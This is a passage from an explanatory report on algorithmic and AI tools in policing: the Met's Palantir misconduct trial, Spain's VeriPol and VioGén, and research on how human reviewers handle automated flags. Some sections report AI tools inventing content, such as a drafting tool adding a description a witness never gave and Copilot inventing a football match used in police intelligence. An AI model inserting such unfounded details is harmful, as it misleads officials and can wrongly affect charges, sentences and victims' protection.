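| Serious crime and corruption | 2 arrests, and 2 more officers suspended and under investigation for gross misconduct |
| Altering shift records for money or other personal gain | 98 officers under assessment for misconduct, and about 500 prevention notices |
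| Breaking the rules on working from home | 42 senior leaders under assessment for misconduct |
| Failing to declare membership of the Freemasons | 12 officers under investigation for gross misconduct, and 30 prevention notices |

The number of arrests soon rose to three, according to Police Professional's *Metropolitan Police Federation warns officers not to take work phones home* (2026). If nobody appears in the table twice, the operation affected nearly 700 people. About three-quarters of them received only a prevention notice, a form of warning.

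Most of these findings required no prediction. The Met expects operational officers to spend 80% to 100% of their working time in the office, and some of the senior leaders had spent less than 40% in any Met building. Software can find them by comparing attendance with the rule, and an investigator can check the result against the same records. The results show that a force can find breaches it had been missing, including some by its own commanders, by combining its records. Most of the findings didn't depend on prediction, so they provide little evidence about whether a risk score can identify a corrupt officer.

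Even a correct match needs an explanation, because an officer might be away from the building to give evidence in court. The Met accepts this, and a spokesperson quoted in The Independent's *Police federation consider legal action against Met over use of Palantir* (2026) said the software "does not replace further fact-finding and professional judgement" by the staff who handle individual cases.

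*New fears over spread of Palantir's influence* (Colbert and Osborne-Crowley, 2026) reports the account of one of the 500 people with notices, an officer warned for changing working days on the shift system. One of the changes was to cancel a day's leave, booked for a birthday, to sit a work exam. The officer argued that a basic investigation would have established this quickly. This is a single anonymous account and may leave something out. If it is accurate, the software correctly identified the shift change but lacked the reason for it.

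Innocent shift changes are probably common. *Watched, not led* (Matthews, 2026), an essay by a board member of the Police Federation of England and Wales, cites practitioners' accounts of about 20,000 cancelled rest days a month at the Met. That would be about two cancellations a month for every three of the force's roughly 30,000 frontline officers. Matthews doesn't vouch for the figure, but if it is roughly right, anyone searching the shift system for suspicious changes would have to rule out many ordinary ones.

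Jukes reports that the trial uncovered 7,000 anomalies that "may indicate error or manipulation", but the letter doesn't give the number of each. The Met's announcement gives the number of officers under assessment, but not the number of flags its staff examined and rejected. Without that number, nobody outside the force can calculate the precision of the flags or tell how often reviewers rejected them.

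The table includes 30 notices about Freemasonry that the Met described as being for "suspected but uncorroborated" membership, so the force knew it lacked confirmation when it sent them. It may see a notice as a mild enough warning to send without confirmation, and an officer with nothing to declare can presumably reply. But the mildest outcome also reached by far the most people, so inadequate checking would produce the most mistakes there.

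### Safeguards that came later than the data

The trial was meant to last eight to twelve weeks but ran for six months. According to Computer Weekly, staff data began flowing into Palantir's software on 18 December 2025. On 12 March 2026 the assessment recorded that a basic version was still not ready to test, because staff were loading more data and building dashboards. The week of investigations followed in April.

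When the force wrote the assessment, automatic limits on who could see what were only partly in place, and access logging was still only planned. Access logs let an auditor find out who opened an officer's record and when. Without them, a force can't easily prove that a person looked at every flag. The senior officer responsible for the project accepted testing on the live system instead of a separate one to avoid slowing the trial.

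The assessment included a question about whether the force planned to consult the people whose data it would process, and the answer was "Considered and not required." But on 31 March the Met's data protection officer recommended giving all employees a document that explained the project's purpose and scope and answered likely questions. The officer also noted that the force had collected the data for other purposes and would have to tell staff about the change. The assessment also included a warning that transferring everything the force held would be unjustified unless the force could show why it needed each category.

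The document was still changing when Computer Weekly received it in June, so the Met may have fixed some of these problems since. The Met declined to answer detailed questions about them.

### From a flag to a dismissal

In October 2026 the Met dismissed James Deller, who led its volunteer officers. Hits Radio's *Chief of Met volunteer force fired over intimate images after Palantir probe* reports that in the summer of 2025 Deller used a police phone to photograph intimate images of a woman displayed on a personal phone. The images had arrived on WhatsApp, set to disappear after one viewing. Deller sent the copies to the personal phone and deleted them from the police phone. Investigators discovered this during the April operation, using Palantir's software and the force's existing monitoring of work devices.

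This is the best documented success of the trial. The woman may never have known that the copies existed, so the force could hardly have waited for her to complain. Before anyone lost a job, a misconduct hearing considered specific acts on a specific phone, so nobody had to trust a score. But the dismissal doesn't show that the hundreds of notices about shifts were reliable, because they rest on a different kind of data and probably on much less checking.

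The trial has continued past several end dates. The Met planned to continue it as part of a £50 million Palantir contract that would also have automated intelligence analysis. In May the mayor's office blocked the contract because, as the London Assembly explains, the force had seriously considered only one supplier. In June the office extended the trial for a year while the force holds an open competition for a long-term supplier, according to Police Professional's *MOPAC grants MPS a 12-month extension to Palantir pilot* (2026). On 2 December the head of Palantir's UK business told Assembly members that the company was running a pilot on "integrity problems within the Met", presumably the same trial under its extension, according to Jaffer (2026), in *Low public trust in Met police AI as Palantir returns*.

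### Opening the files in California

London's software shows its results to managers, while the Police Records Access Project lets the public search files about officers. California made some of these files public from 2019, including those on police shootings, serious uses of force, and confirmed cases of dishonesty or sexual assault. The right to request a file is of limited use to people who don't know which of several hundred agencies holds it. Journalists, universities and civil-liberties groups therefore collected the files and in 2025 opened a database of about 1.5 million pages from roughly 12,000 cases.

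The files are long and every agency arranges them differently. The project uses LLMs to extract the details that make a case searchable, and people supervise the work manually. A wrong name or a missed officer is as possible here as it was with the Innocence Project's files in New Orleans. But here a search leads to the documents, so a lawyer or reporter who finds a case can read what the investigators wrote before drawing a conclusion.

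The database still makes some mistakes easier. A user may confuse two officers who share a name, or count the results for each officer and treat the totals as a ranking, although the project never produced one. An agency that investigates thoroughly and releases its files promptly can look worse than one that does neither. A search that finds nothing also proves little, because most complaints fall outside the categories that the law makes public and extraction may have missed the name. These errors are harder to control than those inside a police department, because review is left to whoever is searching.

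### Unread records and unannounced monitoring

The case for all these systems starts with how few records about officers people would otherwise review. Supervisors watch only a small part of their officers' footage, and misconduct files sit largely unread in archives. Warning signs about one officer may be spread over several departments, each of which sees something too minor to act on. Matthews criticises the Met's project but accepts this argument, citing Wayne Couzens and David Carrick, two officers whose behaviour the force should have stopped far earlier. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, has argued that the trial lets the force look for patterns of risk instead of waiting for a colleague or a member of the public to complain, and Jukes calls the result "game changing".

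The Metropolitan Police Federation, which represents more than 30,000 officers, objects first that nobody told it Palantir would be involved, although it had known for several weeks that the force would upgrade its monitoring of work devices. The impact assessment largely supports this complaint. Similarly, PCS, the civilian staff's union, told Colbert and Osborne-Crowley that the Met had informally mentioned plans to monitor staff but had not formally consulted the union. The Met had no good reason to hide the system's existence from 50,000 people, and its own data protection officer saw no need to. A force could reasonably keep quiet about an investigation into a particular officer, who might destroy evidence, but that doesn't justify concealing the whole system.

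The two sides also disagree about what the software does. The Federation says it continuously tracks officers' locations, including on rest days. It has advised members to be extremely careful about carrying work phones off duty and is considering legal action over officers' right to a private life. Jukes told the London Assembly in May that officers were under no "additional surveillance in the workplace", yet the June letter praises an "always on" tool that can identify wrongdoing around the clock. Both statements could be true if the force collects no new data about its officers but examines what it has far more often than before. For an officer with a work phone at home, more frequent examination may matter as much as new data collection would.

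Liberty, which campaigns for stronger limits on police technology, told the Assembly in December that freedom-of-information requests reveal too little about how the police use AI. Jaffer reports Liberty's complaint that very few forces follow a transparency standard that all 43 in England and Wales signed up to in 2023. Although Liberty speaks for people whom the police watch, it wants much the same thing on this point as the Federation, which speaks for the police. Publishing the number of rejected flags would partly satisfy both without identifying anyone.

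The disagreement about fairness is harder to resolve. Matthews argues that many complaints may reflect proactive work in a difficult area, sickness may come from trauma, and a change in finances may mean a divorce. The Chicago research suggests that complaints carry some information beyond how active an officer is, so a force needn't ignore them. It doesn't show that the same is true of sickness or debt, and an investigator can't use it to determine which explanation fits a particular officer.

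The Met presents combining welfare and discipline as a benefit, because early warning lets it offer support as well as take action. Matthews wants the force to keep the two kinds of data apart. The audit of the American models gives a reason to agree, since a list that is wrong about 72 people in 100 may be good enough for offering help but far too poor for starting investigations. An exhausted officer can't know whether a flag will lead to help or an investigation, and may decide it is safest not to report being ill.

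## What happened when report text was used to judge members of the public?

The Met's officers have a federation that can object when software flags them. People who report a robbery usually have no such help, and may never learn that software has scored their report. In 2018, Spain's National Police introduced VeriPol, software that estimated from the text of a robbery report how likely it was that the robbery had never happened.

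Reporting an invented crime is a crime in Spain, so a high score could turn a victim into a suspect. *An Algorithm That Can Spot When People Lie to the Police* (Rodríguez Mega, 2019) recounts how Miguel Camacho Collados, then a police inspector in Granada, became frustrated by how many fake robberies his team had to deal with. He told Scientific American, which published the article, that some people wanted insurance money, while others wanted to hide the loss of something valuable from family or friends.

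### How VeriPol scored a report

VeriPol turned the whole text of a report into one number about the person who had come to the police, whereas the Rochester system extracts who did what. Quijano-Sánchez, Liberatore and colleagues, including Camacho Collados, explain how VeriPol did this in *Applying automatic text-based detection of deceptive language to police reports* (2018).

The software reduces each word to its dictionary form and drops common words such as articles. It also drops the names of provinces and regions. Police in some parts of Spain had found far more false reports than others, and experts put this down to the skill and priorities of the local police, not to the honesty of the public. The software then counts each remaining word and adds 79 other measures, such as the number of sentences and of each grammatical type of word. One statistical method picks out the most useful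 features, and another, logistic regression, gives each a weight:

$$P(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n)}}$$

Each *x* is the value of a feature, each *b* after the first is that feature's weight, and *b*<sub>0</sub> is a starting value. If the word "day" appears at all, its weight of 0.4825 multiplies the odds that the report is false by about 1.6, which would raise a probability of 50% to 62%. The word "bus", with a weight of −0.5166, would lower a probability of 50% to 37%.

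| | Raises the probability that the report is false | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack | From behind, or by someone in a motorcycle helmet | A chain taken from the victim's neck, or an attack in the entrance hall at home |
| The attacker | "Barely" seen, or not recognised | A beard, hair, height or build |
| Other people and documents | An insurance policy or phone contract | A doctor, a neighbour or a police officer |
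| The writing | A short report with short sentences and many negations | A longer report with more detail |

Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that liars give fewer details and dwell on the stolen property, which may well be true on average. But a genuine victim robbed from behind by a stranger in a helmet will also have seen little, and may well mention insurance because the phone was insured. The features in the middle column fit such a victim as well as they fit a liar.

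### One officer's labels

The team trained VeriPol on 1,122 robbery reports from 2015, 534 labeled "true" and 588 labeled "false". One officer with long interrogation experience assigned the labels over two years, and the team left out many reports that the officer couldn't classify with confidence.

The team tested the model by training it on all the reports but one, having it classify the one left out, and repeating this for every report. VeriPol matched the officer's label 91.5% of the time. It missed 43 of the 588 false reports and classified 52 of the 534 true ones as false, so it would have cast suspicion on nearly one in ten honest complainants. Most of those 52 had scores close to 50%, and the team advised officers to adjust the threshold based on their own experience.

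These results measure how well VeriPol reproduced one person's judgement on the clearer cases. Two other expert officers read 659 of the same reports and matched the labels only 76% and 73% of the time, against 93% for VeriPol. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues take this as evidence that the software detects patterns that experts miss. It could also mean that experienced officers often disagree about who is lying, and that VeriPol had learned one officer's habits. If the labels are right, though, VeriPol would have been much less likely than either of the other officers to classify an honest complainant's report as false, since those officers did so for 37% and 61% of the true reports.

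About half of the training reports were false, but the police had proved only 3.98% of Spain's robbery reports false in 2015. If the real share was near 4%, then at the published error rates, about seven in ten reports flagged as false would be true. The team suspected that the real share was far higher, because 81% of robbery cases were still open and the department that had cleared the most false reports put its own share at 57.68%. But an open case is weak evidence that a report is false, because real robberies also go unsolved.

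### Two weeks in Murcia and Málaga

In June 2017 the police tried VeriPol in a total of ten departments, for one week in Murcia and one in Málaga. Two officers who specialised in false reports travelled to each city to install the software, train local staff and supervise. VeriPol scored every new robbery report and every robbery case from 2017 that was still open. Officers then questioned complainants whose reports had a high score and counted a report as false only if the complainant confessed.

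Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues report that 83.54% of the people questioned confessed. Their counts of confirmed false reports are inconsistent, with 25 in Murcia and 39 in Málaga in the text but 31 and 49 in the results table. The separate success rates, 81.58% in Murcia and 84.78% in Málaga, fit 31 confessions from 38 people and 39 from 46. On any of these counts, the police closed many more false reports than in an average June, when they closed about 3 in Murcia and 12 in Málaga.

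Most of the people who confessed had probably lied, so the pilot did uncover false reports. It is much harder to say how much VeriPol contributed. In the earlier Junes, no specialists visited, and nobody went back through all the cases still open since January. The same specialists might have found many of the same lies by reading the backlog themselves. A fair test would have sent a second pair of specialists to similar police stations without the software.

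The score also influenced the confessions that were supposed to confirm it. Officers used it to decide whom to question, and an officer who expects a lie may press harder and longer. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues argue that VeriPol's real precision must have been at least 83.54%, because some liars will have refused to confess. This follows only if every confession was true and officers questioned everyone with a high score. People sometimes confess to things they haven't done, and the team cites research on false confessions. The team also doesn't say how many high-scoring reports led to no questioning. If officers questioned people only in the most suspicious cases, the confession rate for all the flagged reports could have been much lower.

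Reports with low scores received no comparable check. If officers had questioned 84 low-scoring complainants just as hard and 60% had confessed, VeriPol's flags would have added fairly little. If 2% had confessed, the flags would have been extremely useful. The pilot's results are compatible with both outcomes. For the same reason, the pilot can't show what share of all false reports VeriPol found.

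If 38 and 46 are the right totals, 14 people were questioned on suspicion of inventing a robbery and didn't confess. Some may have been lying, and others may have been real robbery victims. Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues don't describe what happened to them. All 21 officers and officials who answered a questionnaire found VeriPol useful, and the police began installing it in their reporting system.

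### Whose words did VeriPol read?

VeriPol judged complainants by texts they hadn't written. In Spain, an officer listens to the complainant and types up the account, which the complainant then signs. "We never do a strict transcription of what the complainant says", an officer told the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch for *Spanish police plan to extend use of its lie-detector*. The officer added that most sentences have to start with "that". VeriPol's training course also taught officers to write in a way that suited the software.

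Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that officers write the reports, but still interpret features of the text as signs of how people lie. An officer who hears that the victim saw the attacker for a second can write "barely saw him" or "saw him briefly", and the first counts as a sign of lying. An officer who doubts a complainant may also ask fewer questions and write less. VeriPol scores short reports as more likely to be false, so its score could reflect the officer's own doubt but look like independent support for it.

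*Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a review of Spanish police and prison software by lawyers and mathematicians in Valencia, warns that such a model could work against complainants with a weaker command of the language. The reviewers couldn't test this because the police had released too little data.

Data from everyday use don't support the idea that most robbery reports are invented. Figures obtained by AlgorithmWatch show that police ran 49,702 complaints through VeriPol in 2019 and opened cases for false reporting in 2,338 of them, or 4.7%. That is close to the 3.98% that police had proved false in 2015 without the software, although the 2019 figure also covers pickpocketing and purse snatching. A ministry source said that VeriPol flagged about one complaint in 20. The version that Quijano-Sánchez and colleagues tested would have flagged nearly a tenth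 of true reports, in addition to any false ones, so the police were probably using a stricter threshold, or the software worked differently on everyday reports.

### The end of VeriPol

The police stopped using VeriPol on 21 October 2024. According to Civio's *Spanish National Police stop using Veripol, its star AI*, the Interior Ministry's explanation was that the tool isn't valid in judicial proceedings, which leaves open whether its scores were accurate. Civio found no official statement linking the decision to the Valencia team's criticisms, published a few weeks earlier, or to the European Union's AI regulation, published that summer. Officers had largely given up on VeriPol by then. They ran only 3,762 complaints through it in 2022, and some officers interviewed by AlgorithmWatch in 2020 considered it hardly accurate.

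Civio, a Spanish newsroom that campaigns for public access to information, had been asking for technical details since February 2023. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to provide them, but the ministry sent links to press releases. Neither Civio nor AlgorithmWatch identifies an honest complainant whom the police accused because of VeriPol. Such a person would be hard to find because the police have never published what happened after each flag, and complainants may not know that their reports were flagged.

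Under VeriPol's human review, officers decided what to do with every score, and a complaint counted as false only once the complainant admitted it was. This prevented automatic accusations, but a person could still be questioned as a suspect because an officer had used the word "barely" in the report.

### From an interview to a charge

An officer could see VeriPol's score and ignore it, but a false detail that a large language model adds to a witness statement is hard to spot because it looks like the rest of the text. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM Evaluation PROBabLE Futures Policy Brief* that UK police forces are already adopting such models at several stages of the criminal justice process, and that a new national centre for AI in policing will probably speed up adoption.

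In *Responsible AI in criminal justice*, Calder, Oswald and colleagues (2026) examine how mistakes could affect cases in England and Wales. They list 15 police tasks that language models could perform within five years, 17 risks, and 42 examples of possible consequences, including cases that wrongly go ahead or wrongly stop. Most of the examples are reasoned predictions of how a mistake could do harm, so they don't show how often it will. The group also says that it paid little attention to benefits, and that people leave things out of statements too.

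One of the examples comes from a real trial by Hertfordshire police, who interview some victims of domestic abuse by video. They used a tool called ADA to transcribe the audio and draft a witness statement from it. One draft included the sentence "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although the witness hadn't described the woman at all. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found this in the developers' error log, so somebody had caught it. They report in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence* that such inventions became easier to prevent as the trial went on.

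If nobody had caught the error, it could have affected the decision to charge. In serious cases the Crown Prosecution Service makes that decision, and it first asks whether there is enough reliable evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. A physical description in a statement suggests that the witness got a good look at the person. An erroneous mention of brown hair makes a weak case look stronger if the suspect happens to have brown hair, and may cause a sound case to collapse if she is blonde.

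If software then extracted the hair colour from the signed statement, the linked sentence would support it, and only the interview recording would show that the witness never said it. *2024 2025 police star fund project outcomes* describes a prototype that South Yorkshire Police have already built, which picks out key people and events from case records and assesses the evidence.

Omissions can matter just as much. Calder and colleagues note that language models' built-in safeguards may remove swearing. The exact words can be essential to proving an offence, so a cleaned-up statement could lead to a lesser charge or none. Some transcription tools also use a language model to tidy the text and correct who said what. Calder and colleagues warn that this can add new errors if nobody has adapted the model to the task. For example, if a victim quotes her partner saying "I'll kill you" and the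 transcript doesn't show that she is quoting him, the threat appears to be hers.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird compare ADA's account of one disguised case with an officer's account of the same interview:

| Event | ADA's version | The officer's version |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the witness | He tried to strangle her, then stopped of his own accord | He put his hands around her neck for a few seconds but didn't squeeze |
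| Her emergency call | He took the phone from her hand and ended the call | He knocked the phone out of her hand |
| Date of the attack | A Sunday morning | Sunday 18 February 2024 |

A prosecutor could reasonably reach different conclusions from the two versions. Officers also choose their words, so the right-hand column isn't necessarily correct. The recording could show which version is closer to what the witness said.

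The defence may be able to expose such errors at trial, but most cases end in a guilty plea. Calder and colleagues cite official figures of 73% in the magistrates' courts and 61% in the Crown Court. After a guilty plea, the prosecution may describe the offence to the court from a case summary, which police can generate from the statements. In another of the group's examples, an invented detail passes from a statement into that summary, and the judge sentences the defendant for something more or less serious than what they did. The same detail may later affect which prison the person goes to and when they get parole.

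### The same transcript in a risk form

ADA also used the transcript to prepare a form for assessing how much danger a domestic-abuse victim is in, which meant extracting the answers to fixed questions from free text. An officer still made the final assessment, and one officer told Walley and Glasspoole-Bird that the forms weren't yet up to standard.

In another entry in the error log, ADA wrote that a man had "a known history of violence", which wasn't in the interview. That mistake was in a statement, but if it were on a risk form, an officer who believed it would probably rate the man as more dangerous. Calder and colleagues describe how an inflated risk assessment could contribute to a prison sentence for someone who shouldn't receive one. If the software instead leaves out a threat, the form may understate the danger, and the police may offer the victim less protection than she needs.

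An officer who sees the history of violence in both the statement and the form might also take this for two pieces of evidence, even though the same software produced both from one interview.

### Corrected errors in the witness box

A correction doesn't always end the harm. Suppose the officer deletes the mention of brown hair before the witness signs. Calder and colleagues write that the police should still list the earlier draft among the material that the prosecution holds but doesn't plan to use. A defence barrister can then ask the witness why her first statement described the woman's hair and the final one doesn't. She can truthfully answer that she never mentioned it, but the jury may still think her story changed.

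The barrister would be doing nothing wrong, since part of the job is to test the prosecution's evidence. Disclosure also protects suspects, who might otherwise never learn that software had generated a false history of violence. But even a mistake that a reviewer caught can damage the credibility of the witness, who may be a victim of abuse. A long series of drafts can also make it look as if the police shaped her account.

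Officers can face the same problem. Their statements about an incident are often similar already, and a language model may make them almost identical. Calder and colleagues note that the defence could then suggest that the officers had colluded.

Some police forces may have adopted AI tools for drafting court statements too quickly. The national body Police.AI has told some forces to stop using these tools until it has assessed the risks, according to *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*, a blog post by the compliance company VinciWorks.

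### A football match that never took place

In 2025 the authorities banned fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match in the West Midlands, partly because of police intelligence that later proved inaccurate. One item concerned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. In a January 2026 letter quoted by Calder and colleagues, the chief constable of West Midlands Police said the false information came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

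Text generated by Copilot was used in an official decision. The mistake was not an extraction error, because Copilot wasn't turning a police report into facts. The false match was only one part of the intelligence, so the fans might not have been able to attend even without it.

The chief constable also wrote that the force had believed the match came from a Google search. Whoever passed the item on had evidently not recorded where it came from, so even the force's leadership was mistaken about its source. Anyone who had asked for the original page or report would have found that none existed.

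## How often do human reviewers catch a system's mistakes?

A simple check would have exposed the invented football match. The Rochester warning relies on people making such checks before they act on extracted facts. Reviewers catch some mistakes, but they also approve wrong outputs and reject correct ones.

Suppose a sergeant reviews the software's flags about Park and Lee, the two invented officers. The sergeant may approve a wrong flag simply because the software produced it, or may overlook a problem that the software didn't flag. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes these as two kinds of error within what psychologists call automation bias. A sergeant who already thinks Lee is rough may approve a doubtful flag about Lee and reject an equally doubtful one about Park. Accepting outputs that match one's prejudices is called selective adherence. A sergeant who distrusts software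 may reject correct flags, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

Telling the sergeant to be more sceptical might reduce automation bias, but it would also encourage them to reject correct flags, and it wouldn't stop them favouring Park.

### The 670 flags after review

In the invented police force whose software searched 10,000 narratives for knife threats, 180 of the 670 flags were right and 490 were wrong. Let *T* be the number of true flags, *F* the number of false ones, *k* the share of true flags that reviewers keep, and *j* the share of false flags that they reject. After review, the share of the remaining flags that are right is

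$$\frac{kT}{kT + (1-j)F}$$

If reviewers keep 95% of the true flags and reject 80% of the false ones, 171 true flags and 98 false ones remain, so more than a third of the flags they approve are wrong.

| False flags rejected | True flags left | False flags left | Share still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 180 | 490 | 73% |
| 50% | 171 | 245 | 59% |
| 80% | 171 | 98 | 36% |
| 95% | 171 | about 25 | 13% |
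| 99% | 171 | about 5 | 3% |

If reviewers reject 95% of the false flags, about one in eight of the remaining flags will still be wrong. To reduce that to one in twenty, they would have to reject more than 98% of the false flags.

The reviewers also wrongly rejected nine correct flags and never saw the 20 threats that the software missed, so 29 of the 200 knife threats are missing from the final list. At one minute per narrative, reviewing the flags takes about 11 hours. Nobody would read the other 9,330 narratives, because that would take about 155 hours and turn up at most 20 threats.

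A single rejection rate also doesn't show which mistakes get through review. Suppose 300 of the false flags link to a sentence that plainly describes no threat, such as "S had a knife in his bag". The other 190 link to a sentence like "V stated S pointed a knife at him", but V withdraws the claim later in the narrative. A reviewer who reads only the linked sentences could reject the first 300 but miss the other 190. If the reviewer also kept 171 true flags, 53% of the approved flags would be wrong. If the reviewer read each narrative to the end and also caught nine in ten of the withdrawn claims, the share would fall to 10%.

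### Do people trust algorithms too much?

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias and selective adherence in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a decision about teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, those who saw an algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those who saw an expert's.

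The second experiment, with 904 people, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm when investigating childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect the scandal made officials more alert. If they are right, officials can learn to resist a stereotype, but the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

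These results are more reassuring about algorithms than about human review, because the experiments measured whether people trust an algorithm more than they trust a human expert. Participants could have trusted both too much without showing automation bias on this measure.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how Dutch police officers responded to recommendations from a mock predictive-policing system. The officers tended to trust and follow recommendations that matched their own professional judgement, and explanations didn't increase their trust. A reviewer like this will catch mistakes that look odd to an experienced officer, but is much less likely to notice a false flag about someone the police already suspect.

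### Risk scores and job applicants

In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), 554 online workers read short profiles of criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Some also saw an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did alone. They also couldn't judge how accurate they or the algorithm had been, and seeing the score tended to raise their estimates for black defendants and lower them for white ones.

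Participants therefore departed from the score often enough to make their predictions worse, and did so in a racially biased way. This would discourage a police force that wanted reviewers mainly to correct a fairly accurate system. But online workers reading a few lines about a stranger can add little to the algorithm's information, whereas a detective may know a lot that the software doesn't.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, used professionals instead. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The team used the results to train software that predicts how well an applicant will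 do. A "generic" version used the applicant's gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out.

Then 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The team gave 474 of them the fair version of the software, 477 the generic version and 460 no software. Those with software saw a grade for each applicant and how each characteristic had contributed to it. The team told users of the generic version that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

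Despite the warning, they followed it no less than others followed the fair version. Without software, participants somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair version, but with the generic version they discriminated against women and Italians, so their review didn't remove the software's bias. Their own preferences also affected their choices, about as much with software as without it.

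Even when the software clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software, and those who had it earned no more on average than those who didn't. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Yet the generic software's small influence was enough to reverse the treatment of women. A police force that measured only how often its reviewers disagreed with the software would have judged these participants very independent.

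### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

Reviewers did better in a real workplace. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examines a child maltreatment hotline where staff use a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, so the researchers could compare how staff treated correct and incorrect ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

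The staff had a basis for doubting a score because they knew what the caller had said and could consult other records. They also did this work every day and were making decisions about real children. This is the best evidence that human review can work, although the staff still followed some wrong scores. It also comes from one hotline, and implausible scores may be easier to notice than an extracted fact that is wrong but sounds plausible.

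### VioGén's one-way override

In Spain, people have reviewed a police system's automatic ratings millions of times. Police have used the system, VioGén, since July 2007 to assess how likely a man is to attack a woman again after she reports his violence to them. It had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, according to the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the official rules for the current version.

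VioGén rates risk from an officer's answers on a form, not from a written narrative. The officer first gathers information from the victim, witnesses, documents and, where possible, the suspect. Eticas' *Auditoria Externa del sistema VioGen* (2022), an outside audit of an earlier version, describes a form with 35 risk indicators, each marked present or absent. Each one present adds a fixed weight to a total. In a version from the 2010s, a total above 9.353 meant low risk, above 21.886 medium, above 34.715 high and above 45.284 extreme. The developers set these limits partly to match the resources available for protecting women, so a rating also reflects a decision about how to share out police time.

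An officer can raise the automatic rating but can't lower it. The current rules let officers raise it at the end of the assessment, after they have seen it, if they have evidence that the form doesn't cover. Preventing officers from lowering the rating protects women from an officer who doesn't take them seriously, but it also means that review can correct only ratings that are too low. A reviewer of extracted flags, by contrast, can usually only remove them.

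Officers can change the automatic rating, but Eticas reports that they keep it in 95% of cases. BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* traces that figure to a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas's audit had only limited data. Spanish officials gave about the same figure to the New York Times, whose investigation appeared in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour has barely changed in ten years or the officials were repeating the old number.

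### Why 95% acceptance proves little

The acceptance rate can't show whether critics quoted by the BBC are right to suggest that the police have handed over their judgement to an algorithm. If 50 of 1,000 ratings are too low, an officer who raises exactly those 50 accepts 95% of the ratings. An officer who raises 50 at random also accepts 95%, but corrects only two or three of the mistakes.

The rate at which officers change a system's ratings shows how often they catch its mistakes only if someone knows how many ratings were wrong. If 200 of 1,000 ratings were too low and officers raised only 50, they left at least 150 mistakes in place.

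VioGén's design also keeps the number of overrides down. Officers can redo the initial form as often as they need before sending the case to court, within a 72-hour limit, and only the last version counts. An officer who thinks the rating looks too low can check the answers and add a missing threat, which raises the rating without an override. Officers who think a rating is too high cannot record their disagreement, so they appear to accept it.

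Officers don't have to write down their own view of the risk before they see the computer's rating. So when an officer accepts a rating of "low", nobody can tell whether they had already judged the risk to be low or were just reluctant to override the rating.

Officers also have practical reasons to accept VioGén's risk rating. A woman at extreme risk gets round-the-clock police protection, so an officer who raises a rating may commit colleagues to weeks of work. A chief inspector whose officers handle about ten reports of gender violence a day told the BBC that VioGén's calculation is usually adequate.

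### What the killings show

The New York Times found that in a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with VioGén, 55 of the women had been rated at negligible or low risk. These are the cases in which an override could have mattered most. But the ratings do contain information about danger, because only 13% of active cases in 2021 were rated medium or higher, while women with those ratings made up 44% of those killed in the reviewed cases. This comparison is rough because the killings and the case figures come from different years.

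A low rating also never meant that a woman was safe. According to the interior ministry, 14% of women rated at low risk reported being harmed again. A killing after a low rating may be one of the rare outcomes that a low probability allows for, or an officer may have ignored something obvious. To find out which, someone would have to reread each file for evidence that the officer had at the time but the form didn't capture. The Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento de la valoración policial del riesgo 2020* (2020), the official guide to the assessments, tells officers that the rating expresses a probability, is meant to help them decide, and never proves what a woman has reported.

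Much of the published research on VioGén comes from researchers who work on it with the government, a common criticism according to The Markup. Public pressure has so far focused more on the ratings than on how officers review them. The government announced a major overhaul in January 2025, and the current rules took effect that June. In October 2026 the Madrid region asked for an urgent review of the algorithms because only 1% of active cases had a high or extreme rating (López Quiroga, 2026, *Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos*). The share was similarly low in 2021, at 0.85%, and it can't show whether the ratings are too low without evidence of what happened in the other 99% of cases.

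*El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reports that the interior ministry is preparing another protocol, with new risk factors drawn from dozens of murders and attempted murders. Better factors would give officers more accurate ratings to start from, but we still wouldn't know how well officers catch the ratings that are wrong.

### Checking a fact instead of a prediction

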